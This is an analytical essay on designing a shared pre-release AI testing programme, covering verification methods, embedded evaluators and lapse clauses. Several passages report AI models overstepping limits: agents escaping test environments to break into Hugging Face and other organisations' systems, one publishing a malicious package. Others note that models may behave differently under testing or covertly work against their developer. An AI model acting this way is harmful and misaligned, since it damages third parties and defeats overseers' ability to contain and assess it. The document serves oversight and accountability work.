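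A deposit deters this kind of cheating only if checks are likely to catch it. If they catch it half the time, the deposit has to be worth more than 4 to outweigh a gain of 2. If they catch it 80% of the time, a deposit above 2.5 is enough.

### Six claims to check

"Taking part" combines six separate claims. A developer can satisfy five of them and fail the other, and each needs its own evidence.

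| Claim | How a nominal participant could fail it | Evidence that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submitted every qualifying model | It uses its strongest model only inside the company | Records of training runs and computing use that don't match the list of submitted models |
| The model tested is the one in use | It submits a cautious version and sells another | Different weights on its servers, or different replies |
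| Evaluators had the agreed access | It shortens the test or withholds the version without safety filters | The evaluator's dated log of what it received |
| Evaluators tested every model equally hard | It provides slow or faulty access, so testers make fewer attempts | The number of attempts, staff hours and computing budget for each model |
| The evaluator reported its results in full | It uses a right of approval to remove bad results | Gaps between the published results and a list of tests registered in advance |
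| The developer made the agreed fixes | It blocks only the exact prompts that the evaluator reported | New versions of the same attack that still work |

The claim about qualifying models is the hardest to check, because outsiders may not know that a model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what companies could disclose before a large training run, including the start and end dates, the amount of computing, the expected capability and the location of the computing cluster. These details should be consistent, so a long run on a huge cluster that supposedly produced a modest model would need an explanation. Companies could also say in advance which outsiders will test the model and for how many weeks, so that others can later check whether the testing happened as promised.

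A shared programme could ask its evaluator to keep a confidential register of training runs. Suppose a developer's data centres provided 100 million chip-hours in three months, and the developer used 45 million to train registered models and 40 million to serve customers. The evaluator would then ask about the remaining 15 million, which might have gone into failed experiments or an unregistered model. Belfield suggests passing such information through a third party or a government, so that competitors don't share it directly. A register would still miss a model that needed little extra computing, such as one the developer had improved in the last stage of training.

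Developers keep changing a model until its launch, so the tested version can differ from the released one without dishonesty. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to raw reasoning. Such a list also helps readers judge whether the evaluator had the access it was promised.

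Unequal testing effort can make identical models look very different. If each attack has a 1% chance of working, ten attempts will break a model about 10% of the time, and 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum warned that evaluators design their studies inconsistently because the field lacks technical standards. A programme with one evaluator can fix the number of attempts in advance. In a programme with several evaluators, a second evaluator could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests.

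An evaluator needs a second review to check a fix. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It promised another update if the final report contained changes that affected its opinion. An evaluator could check repairs to a model the same way, holding back some test questions for the second review.

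### Comparing a model's replies

An evaluator who has tested a model can investigate whether a public service runs that same model by comparing their replies. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two sets of replies from the same model will differ. The evaluator has to find out whether the service's replies differ from the tested model's by more than chance would explain.

The evaluator sends a set of prompts to the model during the test, several times each, and stores the replies. After the release, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public service and calculates how far apart the two sets of replies are. The evaluator then mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two new sets, calculates the distance again, and repeats this thousands of times. If the original distance is larger than 99% of the random ones, the service is probably running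 something different from the model that was tested.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed tests that compare a service's replies with those of the original model in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test typically detected altered models about 77% of the time. They then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

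Evaluators can compare a public service's replies to chosen prompts with those of the model the developer submitted. This method already works, costs little, and needs no help from the developer after the release. But it doesn't show why the replies differ. The service may have compressed the model to save money, or changed its instructions. Matching replies also don't prove that the two models are identical, because a small change may not affect the replies to those prompts. And a developer that recognised the prompts could send them to the submitted model instead of the released one.

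An evaluator that checks six services every week and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check should expect about three false alarms a year. A suspicious result is therefore a good reason to inspect a developer's servers, but not enough to justify taking its deposit.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same modern hash. The developer can give the evaluator a hash of its model's weights before the test begins. Months later, an inspector can calculate the hash of the weights on the developer's servers and check whether the two match.

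Software companies have used hashes for decades, and hashing a large model takes much less time than testing it. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the inspector has to see the file that is running, because a developer could otherwise send the hash of one model and sell another.

Harmless changes also alter the hash, so a developer that compresses its model to make it cheaper to run has to register the compressed version too. It would also have to register the model's safety filters and standing instructions, because these are separate from the weights and important changes to them don't alter the hash.

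### Sealed hardware

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want to reveal their questions, because a developer could train its model on them. A secure enclave can protect both the weights and the questions. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes using enclaves for safety tests and describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model.

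A test for a shared programme could run in four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and mark the answers.
2. The computer loads the program into the enclave. Its processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. If it is correct, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
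4. The program runs the test and releases only the score and a hash of the weights, both signed.

The signed result is evidence that the agreed program tested weights with that hash, but it doesn't show that the developer submitted its best model. Enclaves also suit fixed sets of questions better than red-teaming, in which people read each reply before deciding what to try next.

Running a model in an enclave usually slows it only modestly on chips designed for this, and cloud companies already sell the service. But everyone has to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which a developer has in its own data centre. A shared programme should therefore run such tests on computers that neither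 the developer nor the evaluator controls.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Tobin South and colleagues applied the idea to AI tests in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint achieved the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. But the test data were public, so the proof couldn't rule out that the developer had trained its model on the questions. The computation needed to produce a proof also rose steeply with the size of the model, which put frontier models out of reach.

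Proving which model produced a particular reply has since become much faster. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. With a single H100 graphics chip, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. At that rate, it would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

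If an evaluator wanted proofs for 10,000 test questions, each totalling 1,024 tokens with its reply, one chip could produce them in about 26 hours. Each proof takes 17 seconds to check and fills about 19 megabytes, so one computer could check them all in about 47 hours, and storing them would take about 190 gigabytes. A testing programme could easily provide this much computing time and storage.

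It would be impractical for a developer to prove which model produced every reply it sends to customers, because producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model. But the evaluator could pose as a customer and afterwards ask for proofs of a random sample of the replies it received. If a developer used a different model for a fraction f of its replies, n random checks would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If it did this for 10% of replies, 30 checks would catch it about 96% of the time, but at 1% the evaluator would need about 300 checks for a similar chance. These checks work only if the developer can't guess which replies the evaluator will check.

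FlashProve can't yet support such checks on a commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an agent uses in a long task, and works with only one type of model. It also needs a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always selects words in the same way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched what this version would have produced. An honest developer would therefore fail the check unless it sold the special version. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products, and describes the published code as an unmaintained research artefact.

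| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | A service probably differs from the tested model | A few thousand replies | Usable now on public services |
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Little computing, but an inspector has to visit | Long established |
| Secure enclave | An agreed program tested particular weights | Modest slowdown, special hardware | Cloud companies sell the hardware; its use for safety tests is experimental |
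| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a reply or a score | Roughly 70 to 95 times the normal chip time with FlashProve | Research prototype |

A programme starting in 2027 could use hashes and compare replies at little cost. Finding a model that the developer never mentioned requires an inspection inside the company, because none of the four methods can reveal one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

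In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Both companies have since admitted evaluators, but on very different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team employee-level access (*An update on independent evaluators*). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

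OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the company's November agreements a pilot and covers topics including on-site security, disputes and conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators announced.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people with employee-like access; no veto over findings |
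| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological part of the August risk report | More limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
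| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it learns |

thezvi points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The members of a shared programme would need exactly that. Apollo's researchers might discover that a model can deceive its developer without ever learning whether OpenAI has submitted all of its models to some other test. METR's work at Anthropic is a better model, because it covers the company's practices.

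It also matters whether evaluators can choose whom they interview. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team and choose which OpenAI employees they speak to. A developer that wanted to hide a model could choose people who had never heard of it. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

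Access is of limited use without enough time. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, their three researchers had only six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Confirming that a developer has submitted all its models should take less work than investigating an attack by hundreds of agents, but a team that visits for six days could still miss something a permanent team would notice.

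Companies have good reason to limit what evaluators see, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates* says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A programme could reduce this risk by keeping evaluators' records on each developer's premises, as OpenAI's on-site arrangements may do.

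### What evaluators may publish

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could at least disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post.

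These disputes mostly concern technical details that might help a competitor. The evaluator can confirm or deny the six claims about participation without revealing such details. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about how the models work from the statement "The developer submitted every qualifying model". Developers could therefore keep their right to redact test results but give up any right to redact the evaluator's findings on participation.

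*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests. It covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. A shared programme could adopt a similar standard, publish its list of items for each model and mark which ones the developer had withheld.

### How strong is an auditor's assurance?

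Two evaluators can do very different amounts of work and both report that a developer took part properly. Accountants deal with this by distinguishing two levels of assurance. To give limited assurance, an auditor makes fewer checks and reports only that it found nothing wrong. To give reasonable assurance, it gathers enough evidence to say that the company's claim is correct in all important respects.

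*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of auditing for AI companies, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. The White House Accord does not require a particular level, but the members of a shared programme should agree on one before anyone signs.

An auditor can also weigh different kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. Documents that staff wrote before they knew about a review are usually more convincing than answers they prepared for it. Automatic logs are better still if the developer can't edit them.

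To make the testing itself easier to check, several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions. Under AEF-1, evaluators answer questions about how they worked and about their conflicts of interest. The public learned from SecureBio's answers that it had received only four of its five agreed days. A disclosure like this lets the other members see that a developer has broken its promise, but it doesn't restore the lost testing time, which is often short to begin with. An employee of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

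Evaluators' independence is hard to guarantee because only a few dozen organisations do evaluations. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays it for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, which doesn't charge developers, said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI companies' employees.

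A programme could make evaluators less dependent on any one company by collecting members' fees in a common fund and letting the organisers choose who tests whom. It could also move evaluators between companies every year or two. An evaluator that needs six months to understand a company's systems would lose much of that knowledge each time it moved, so longer stays are probably better.

### Employees who know about a breach

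An employee may know about a hidden model that no audit would find. Companies already have ways for staff to raise concerns, but these reports go to the employer, which may be the one breaking the agreement. Anthropic, for example, describes an emergency response system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general concerns.

A shared programme needs a way for developers' staff to report suspected breaches to the evaluator. The agreement could require each developer to release its staff from confidentiality duties for these reports, and to tell them so in writing. The evaluator would then look for its own evidence, because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. It could promise not to tell the developer who made the report, although people on a small team might still guess.

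Staff also have to believe that they won't be punished. thezvi reports that three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation later lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from speaking to evaluators. All three researchers criticised the terms of OpenAI's new assessments. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

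### How well have companies kept earlier promises?

Companies' record on voluntary pledges gives some idea of how much checking a programme would need. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the first signatories made in 2023. They turned the commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

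A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies rarely describe their security in detail. The figures therefore don't separate broken promises from those that companies kept without showing anyone. An evaluator with inside access could tell these apart.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish policies on severe risks. Twelve did so, but their policies scored low when Stelling and colleagues assessed them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve policies would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

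These scores rate the written policies, not whether the companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies often promised to act "as appropriate", and seven of the twelve scored zero on using internal auditors. Some policies had also weakened over time without a clear explanation.

A testing agreement can avoid much vagueness by using terms that an evaluator can confirm with a yes or no, such as "the developer gave us 20 business days with the final model" rather than "the developer gave us appropriate access". The more of its terms take this form, the less the agreement depends on the goodwill of whoever does the checking.

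### Taking part is not the same as being safe

A developer could satisfy all six claims and still sell a dangerous model. Its model may have failed the tests, or the tests may not cover the danger that matters most. Models may also behave differently during testing, so even if a hash confirms that the evaluator tested the right model, the results may not show how it behaves with customers.

The programme should report participation and test results separately, because a developer's participation doesn't show how safe its model is. A developer that refuses to join may have a safe model, and one that misses a deadline may have done so to repair a serious fault. If a single certificate covered both, customers would probably read "this company took the tests" as "this model is safe", and a developer could use its participation to advertise a model that had done badly.

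## What should happen when participation falls below the threshold?

Under the illustrative term sheet, a developer can leave with 90 days' notice. The term sheet doesn't specify what the other three members do next, so they would have to negotiate just when a rival had gained an advantage over them. A lapse clause would settle this in advance, but it must cover more than departures.

Participation can fall short in four ways: too few developers sign, a member leaves, a member stays but stops giving the evaluator what it promised, or a new developer outside the programme takes the lead. In the last case, the tests cover less of the danger even though nobody has left. The first two are easy to see, but somebody has to judge whether either of the others has happened.

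### Too few ever join

If too few developers sign by the deadline, the escrow agent returns their money. It is less obvious what should happen to the preparations, such as test questions and software that a sponsor has already paid for.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been below its participation threshold for 30 years. Countries adopted it in 1996, but it takes effect only when all 44 listed states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine that are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. With 179 parties, the treaty would have met almost any threshold based on a simple count, but it would then have taken effect without the countries with the largest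 nuclear arsenals.

An agreement left open indefinitely can lose the members that joined early. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to put itself on the same footing as the United States, which had said it would not seek ratification. A developer that signs early and waits for years may likewise decide that it was foolish to go first. A firm deadline avoids this by limiting the wait.

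Preparations for the treaty have gone far anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing for the treaty to take effect, describes a planned network of 321 stations to detect shock waves, sound and radioactive traces from nuclear explosions. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and eight more were installed but not certified. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the total budget since 1997 at about $3.1 billion. All countries that have signed the treaty can get the data, even if they haven't ratified it.

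Some of the missing countries help with this work. China hosts the one station that gained certification in 2025, and the United States has donated analysis software. Developers that won't accept a launch delay might also help write test questions or report flaws.

Countries can't demand on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until the nine required countries that haven't ratified it do so and it enters into force. When President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests in late 2025, which both deny, nobody could use the treaty to send inspectors. Similarly, an AI programme that never reached its threshold could publish test questions and examine models already on sale, but it would have no right to inspect a company for undisclosed models.

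A programme that runs on preparations alone also becomes harder to sustain over time. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that some countries are behind on their payments and that the European Union is worried about a frozen budget. Much of the monitoring network's equipment is ageing, and CTBTO warns that it can't keep using equipment past its useful life. It would help the sponsor of an AI programme to decide in advance how long it will pay for tests that no developer is obliged to take.

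### A member leaves

A lapse clause is supposed to deter members from leaving, because a developer that leaves can't benefit from a programme that has stopped. This works only if members believe the others would stop if someone left. The six-developer example, in which joining costs 3 and each member provides a benefit of 1 to every developer, shows when they would.

Suppose exactly the required number of developers have joined and one leaves. If the others stop, everyone gains 0. If they ignore the minimum-participation clause and continue, the gains are as follows:

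| Threshold | Each member's gain before the departure | Each remaining member's gain from continuing | Leaver's gain if the others continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If a programme needs four members and has exactly four, one departure leaves three who gain nothing by continuing. Their threat to stop if anyone leaves is therefore believable, and a member that believes it will stay.

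If one developer leaves a programme with a threshold of six, the five remaining members would each give up a gain of 2 by ending the programme. They wrote the clause that requires them to end it, so they can agree to waive it. A developer that expects them to do so gets 5 by leaving and 3 by staying. Others could then leave too, until only four members remain and the total gain has fallen from 18 to 12. A high threshold therefore produces a larger total gain if it is enforced, but it is harder to enforce.

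A threshold of four is not perfectly safe either, because if one member leaves, the other three would break even and might still carry on. A developer would gain by leaving if it thought the chance of them carrying on was above one in three. With a threshold of six, it would have to think the chance was above 60%, but it would also have much stronger reasons to expect the others to continue.

The threat to stop can also weaken as the tests get cheaper. Suppose that after a year of practice, taking part costs each member only 2.5. Four members now gain 1.5 each, but three would still gain 0.5 each, so they would no longer want to stop if the fourth left. The fourth therefore leaves, because it would gain 3 outside the programme instead of 1.5. The programme settles at three members, and the total gain falls from 14 to 10.5. Organisers should therefore recalculate the threshold when costs change,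 and spend some of the savings on benefits that only members receive.

They could also make the clause harder to waive. For example, the evaluator's contract could end automatically and its staff move to other work, so that a programme of five couldn't restart for some time. If the gains in the table are yearly, a developer that leaves a programme of six gets nothing during the wait and 5 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year if it stays. Leaving is then better for the developer only if the wait is shorter than 40% of the period it cares about. That is nearly five months for a developer that looks one year ahead, and nearly ten for one that looks two years ahead. The wait would also hurt the five developers that stayed.

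A member also has a strong reason to leave if it expects another developer to replace it. With a threshold of four, two developers are outside the programme. If a member leaves, either outsider can save the programme by joining, and would get 1 instead of 0 by doing so. The developer that left would then get 4 as an outsider, compared with 1 as a member, so only a deposit worth more than 3 would stop it from leaving. Under the term sheet, a member forfeits its deposit only if it leaves in the first year, and that period may be too short.

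### A member stays, but the testing stops

A member that submits an outdated model still formally counts towards the threshold, so the agreement has to specify when such a member stops counting. The evaluator could report the failure, give the developer 30 days to correct it, and refer any dispute to an arbitrator whom the members chose at the start. The evaluator shouldn't make the final decision, because it may lose its contract if too few members remain.

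A developer can also stop testing for a good reason, as Anthropic did in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it.

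The tests took place in or through an environment run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. On 31 August it announced that external evaluations had resumed, after a pause that Reuters reported as "several weeks".

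The pause could have lasted up to 27 business days, longer than the entire 20-day test in the term sheet. Under a strict lapse clause, it might have counted as Anthropic leaving and released every other member, although stopping was the responsible choice. A better clause would let a developer suspend tests for safety reasons for up to, say, two months and still count as a member. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to keep the untested model off the market until the evaluator had finished with it.

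Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out new conditions for outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks them to cut the test environment off from the internet by default and check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, tell it exactly what is out of bounds, and monitor each run so that they can end it. These precautions are sensible, but a model may score differently without internet access. If one member of a shared programme needs such a change, the evaluator should make it for every member so that their results remain comparable.

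Other Irregular customers had similar problems. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular for giving its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, which the model used to break into another company's systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the environment in an OpenAI incident reported on 4 August, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and said it had no open issues, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

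These companies had not joined a shared programme, yet a single contractor's environments were involved in incidents at all three. In a programme with one evaluator, a fault like this could halt every member's tests at once. A clause triggered only by low membership would not apply, because the programme would still have enough members. Members with a model ready for launch would have to wait while developers outside the programme went ahead. The organisers could reduce this risk by keeping a second evaluator in reserve, with its own test environment, and by deciding beforehand how long a member must wait if neither evaluator can work.

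### A new leader appears outside

Suppose four developers have joined when a newcomer releases a model well ahead of theirs. As in the earlier example with one dominant developer, testing each member's model is now worth only 0.6 to everyone, so the four members would be better off stopping. But a clause based on the number of members doesn't release them, because there are still four.

If members remained bound after participation fell below the threshold, they would probably leave or do as little as possible. Anthropic similarly rewrote its policy when it no longer wanted to be the only company with a firm pledge to pause. A threshold based on a share of the industry's computing power would release members openly, but calculating that share requires figures that developers outside the programme can withhold.

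A scheduled review would be more practical, perhaps every six months and whenever an outside model beats all the members' models on agreed public tests. The members could first invite the newcomer to join. If testing its model is worth 3 to each developer, the four members would gain 12 in total if it joined. The newcomer would gain 3 and pay 3, so it would have no reason to prefer joining or staying out. Even a small reward, such as a lower fee or a seat on the programme's board, could persuade it. The members shouldn't offer it easier tests, because the value of its membership comes from testing its model properly.

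### Choosing a response

Organisers have several alternatives to ending the programme, and each suits some of the four cases better than others.

| Response | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return deposits and dissolve | Too few developers signed by the deadline | Wastes the preparations unless somebody else can use them |
| Grace period | A member has left or broken its terms but might return | The leaver benefits while the others carry on |
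| Smaller programme that publishes less | The remaining members still gain, but an average might expose them | The public learns less |
| Replacement members | A suitable developer outside is willing to join | A member may leave because it expects a replacement |
| Release from costly duties only | A new leader has appeared outside, or the evaluator can't work | Tests may finish after a dangerous model is on sale |
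| Referral to a regulator | A member hides a model or refuses to fix a serious danger | Has little effect if the regulator can't require tests |

A grace period has to be short. If the threshold is four and one of four developers leaves, it gets benefits of 3 a year while the other three continue, and nothing after they stop. Staying would have gained it 1 a year. A developer that looks one year ahead therefore does better by leaving if the grace period is longer than four months. The term sheet's 90 days' notice avoids this problem, because the departing developer remains a member and must keep taking the tests. The others can use that time to look for a replacement.

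The easiest change is to publish less. Under the term sheet, a programme that falls from five members to four only has to stop publishing averages.

Releasing members from only their costly duties can encourage departures. Suppose that after one of four members leaves, the other three drop the launch delay and continue with lighter tests. Each remaining member's tests cost it 1 and give all four developers 0.5 each. The three who stay each make a net gain of 0.5, which is better than stopping, but the leaver gets 1.5 without paying anything, more than the 1 it had as a member. If the lighter programme benefits only its members, the leaver gets nothing and the three still gain 0.5 each. So the members need to agree on the lighter programme in advance and reserve its benefits for those who stay.

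Referring a breach to a regulator would currently achieve little in the United States, where review before release is voluntary. If the government has a separate agreement with the developer, it could ask to test the model under that agreement. The developers would also have to agree at the start that the evaluator may pass on confidential information, because otherwise the evaluator might break its contract by reporting a breach.

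### Access and findings after a split

Two rivals can fall out over business while they are testing each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API on 1 August. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products, and the company said that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

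The dispute arose after the two companies' joint tests, which Anthropic ran in June and early July, and before the results were published on 27 August. Techzine (2025) reports that both companies said the cut-off was unrelated to the exercise. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic had finished its tests and the dispute didn't prevent publication. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence of a connection beyond the closeness of the dates.

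The dispute still shows how easily a commercial quarrel could interrupt testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety matters such as self-harm. The same access can serve product development and safety research. Anthropic promised to keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

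A shared programme could avoid this uncertainty with a separate contract for testing access that lists the permitted uses and remains in force during a commercial dispute. A developer that suspected a rival of misusing the access could ask the evaluator to take over the tests instead of stopping the tests altogether.

When a member leaves, the evaluator should return or delete that member's model, passwords and internal documents. The duty of confidentiality has to continue after the agreement ends, or a developer would risk its secrets every time membership fell. The evaluator should keep two kinds of record for longer: its log of what each developer provided, which it may need to settle a dispute over a deposit, and the details of unrepaired flaws, which it needs to warn every affected company. Those warnings should also go to the company that left, because its customers would otherwise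 suffer for its departure.

The evaluator should also retest the remaining members before publishing a new average, because a departure can reveal one developer's result just as an arrival can.

In reciprocal testing, developers cannot fully take back what they have shared. Engineers will remember which prompts defeated a rival's model, even after deleting the transcripts. The companies will also have seen each other's test questions, so they may need to write new ones. Members that expect the membership to change therefore have a good reason to use an independent evaluator.

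### Should a programme stop automatically?

Joining is safer if members' obligations lapse automatically when participation falls below the threshold. If a developer accepts a three-week delay because its closest rivals do, it wants to be free of the delay as soon as they are. It could lose customers for months if the remaining members must first meet, vote and perhaps negotiate. An automatic clause also gives a member thinking of leaving less reason to hope that the others will continue without it.

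But a threat can't deter a developer from leaving if the developer has no choice, for instance because another company buys it or it stops making frontier models. Suppose each member has a 10% chance a year of leaving for such reasons. If four have joined and the clause requires four, the programme has a 66% chance of surviving the year. If six have joined and the clause requires all six, the chance is 53%. If six have joined and the clause requires four, it is 98%. These figures assume that departures are independent, so survival would be less likely if a new law or a faulty evaluator affected several members at once.

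Automatic lapse also gives each member of a minimum-sized programme a veto for as long as the programme lasts. A developer could sign without making demands and, a year later, threaten to leave unless the evaluator shortened its tests.

The case for continuing the programme is strongest if only members benefit from it. A developer that left a group of six would then lose its gain of 3 and get nothing outside, so the others wouldn't need a threat to keep it. If it had to leave anyway, the remaining five would still gain 2 each. A clause that automatically ended the programme below six members would lose that total gain of 10 without deterring anyone from leaving.

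If outsiders share the benefits, the programme needs the threat, and the clause should apply at the number below which members would actually prefer to stop. In the example, that number is four, even if the organisers waited for all six developers to sign before starting. Only the duties that put members at a disadvantage, such as testing before release, need to end automatically. The remaining members can keep using the evaluator's tests on their own models, and the duty to test before release can return when a fourth developer signs.
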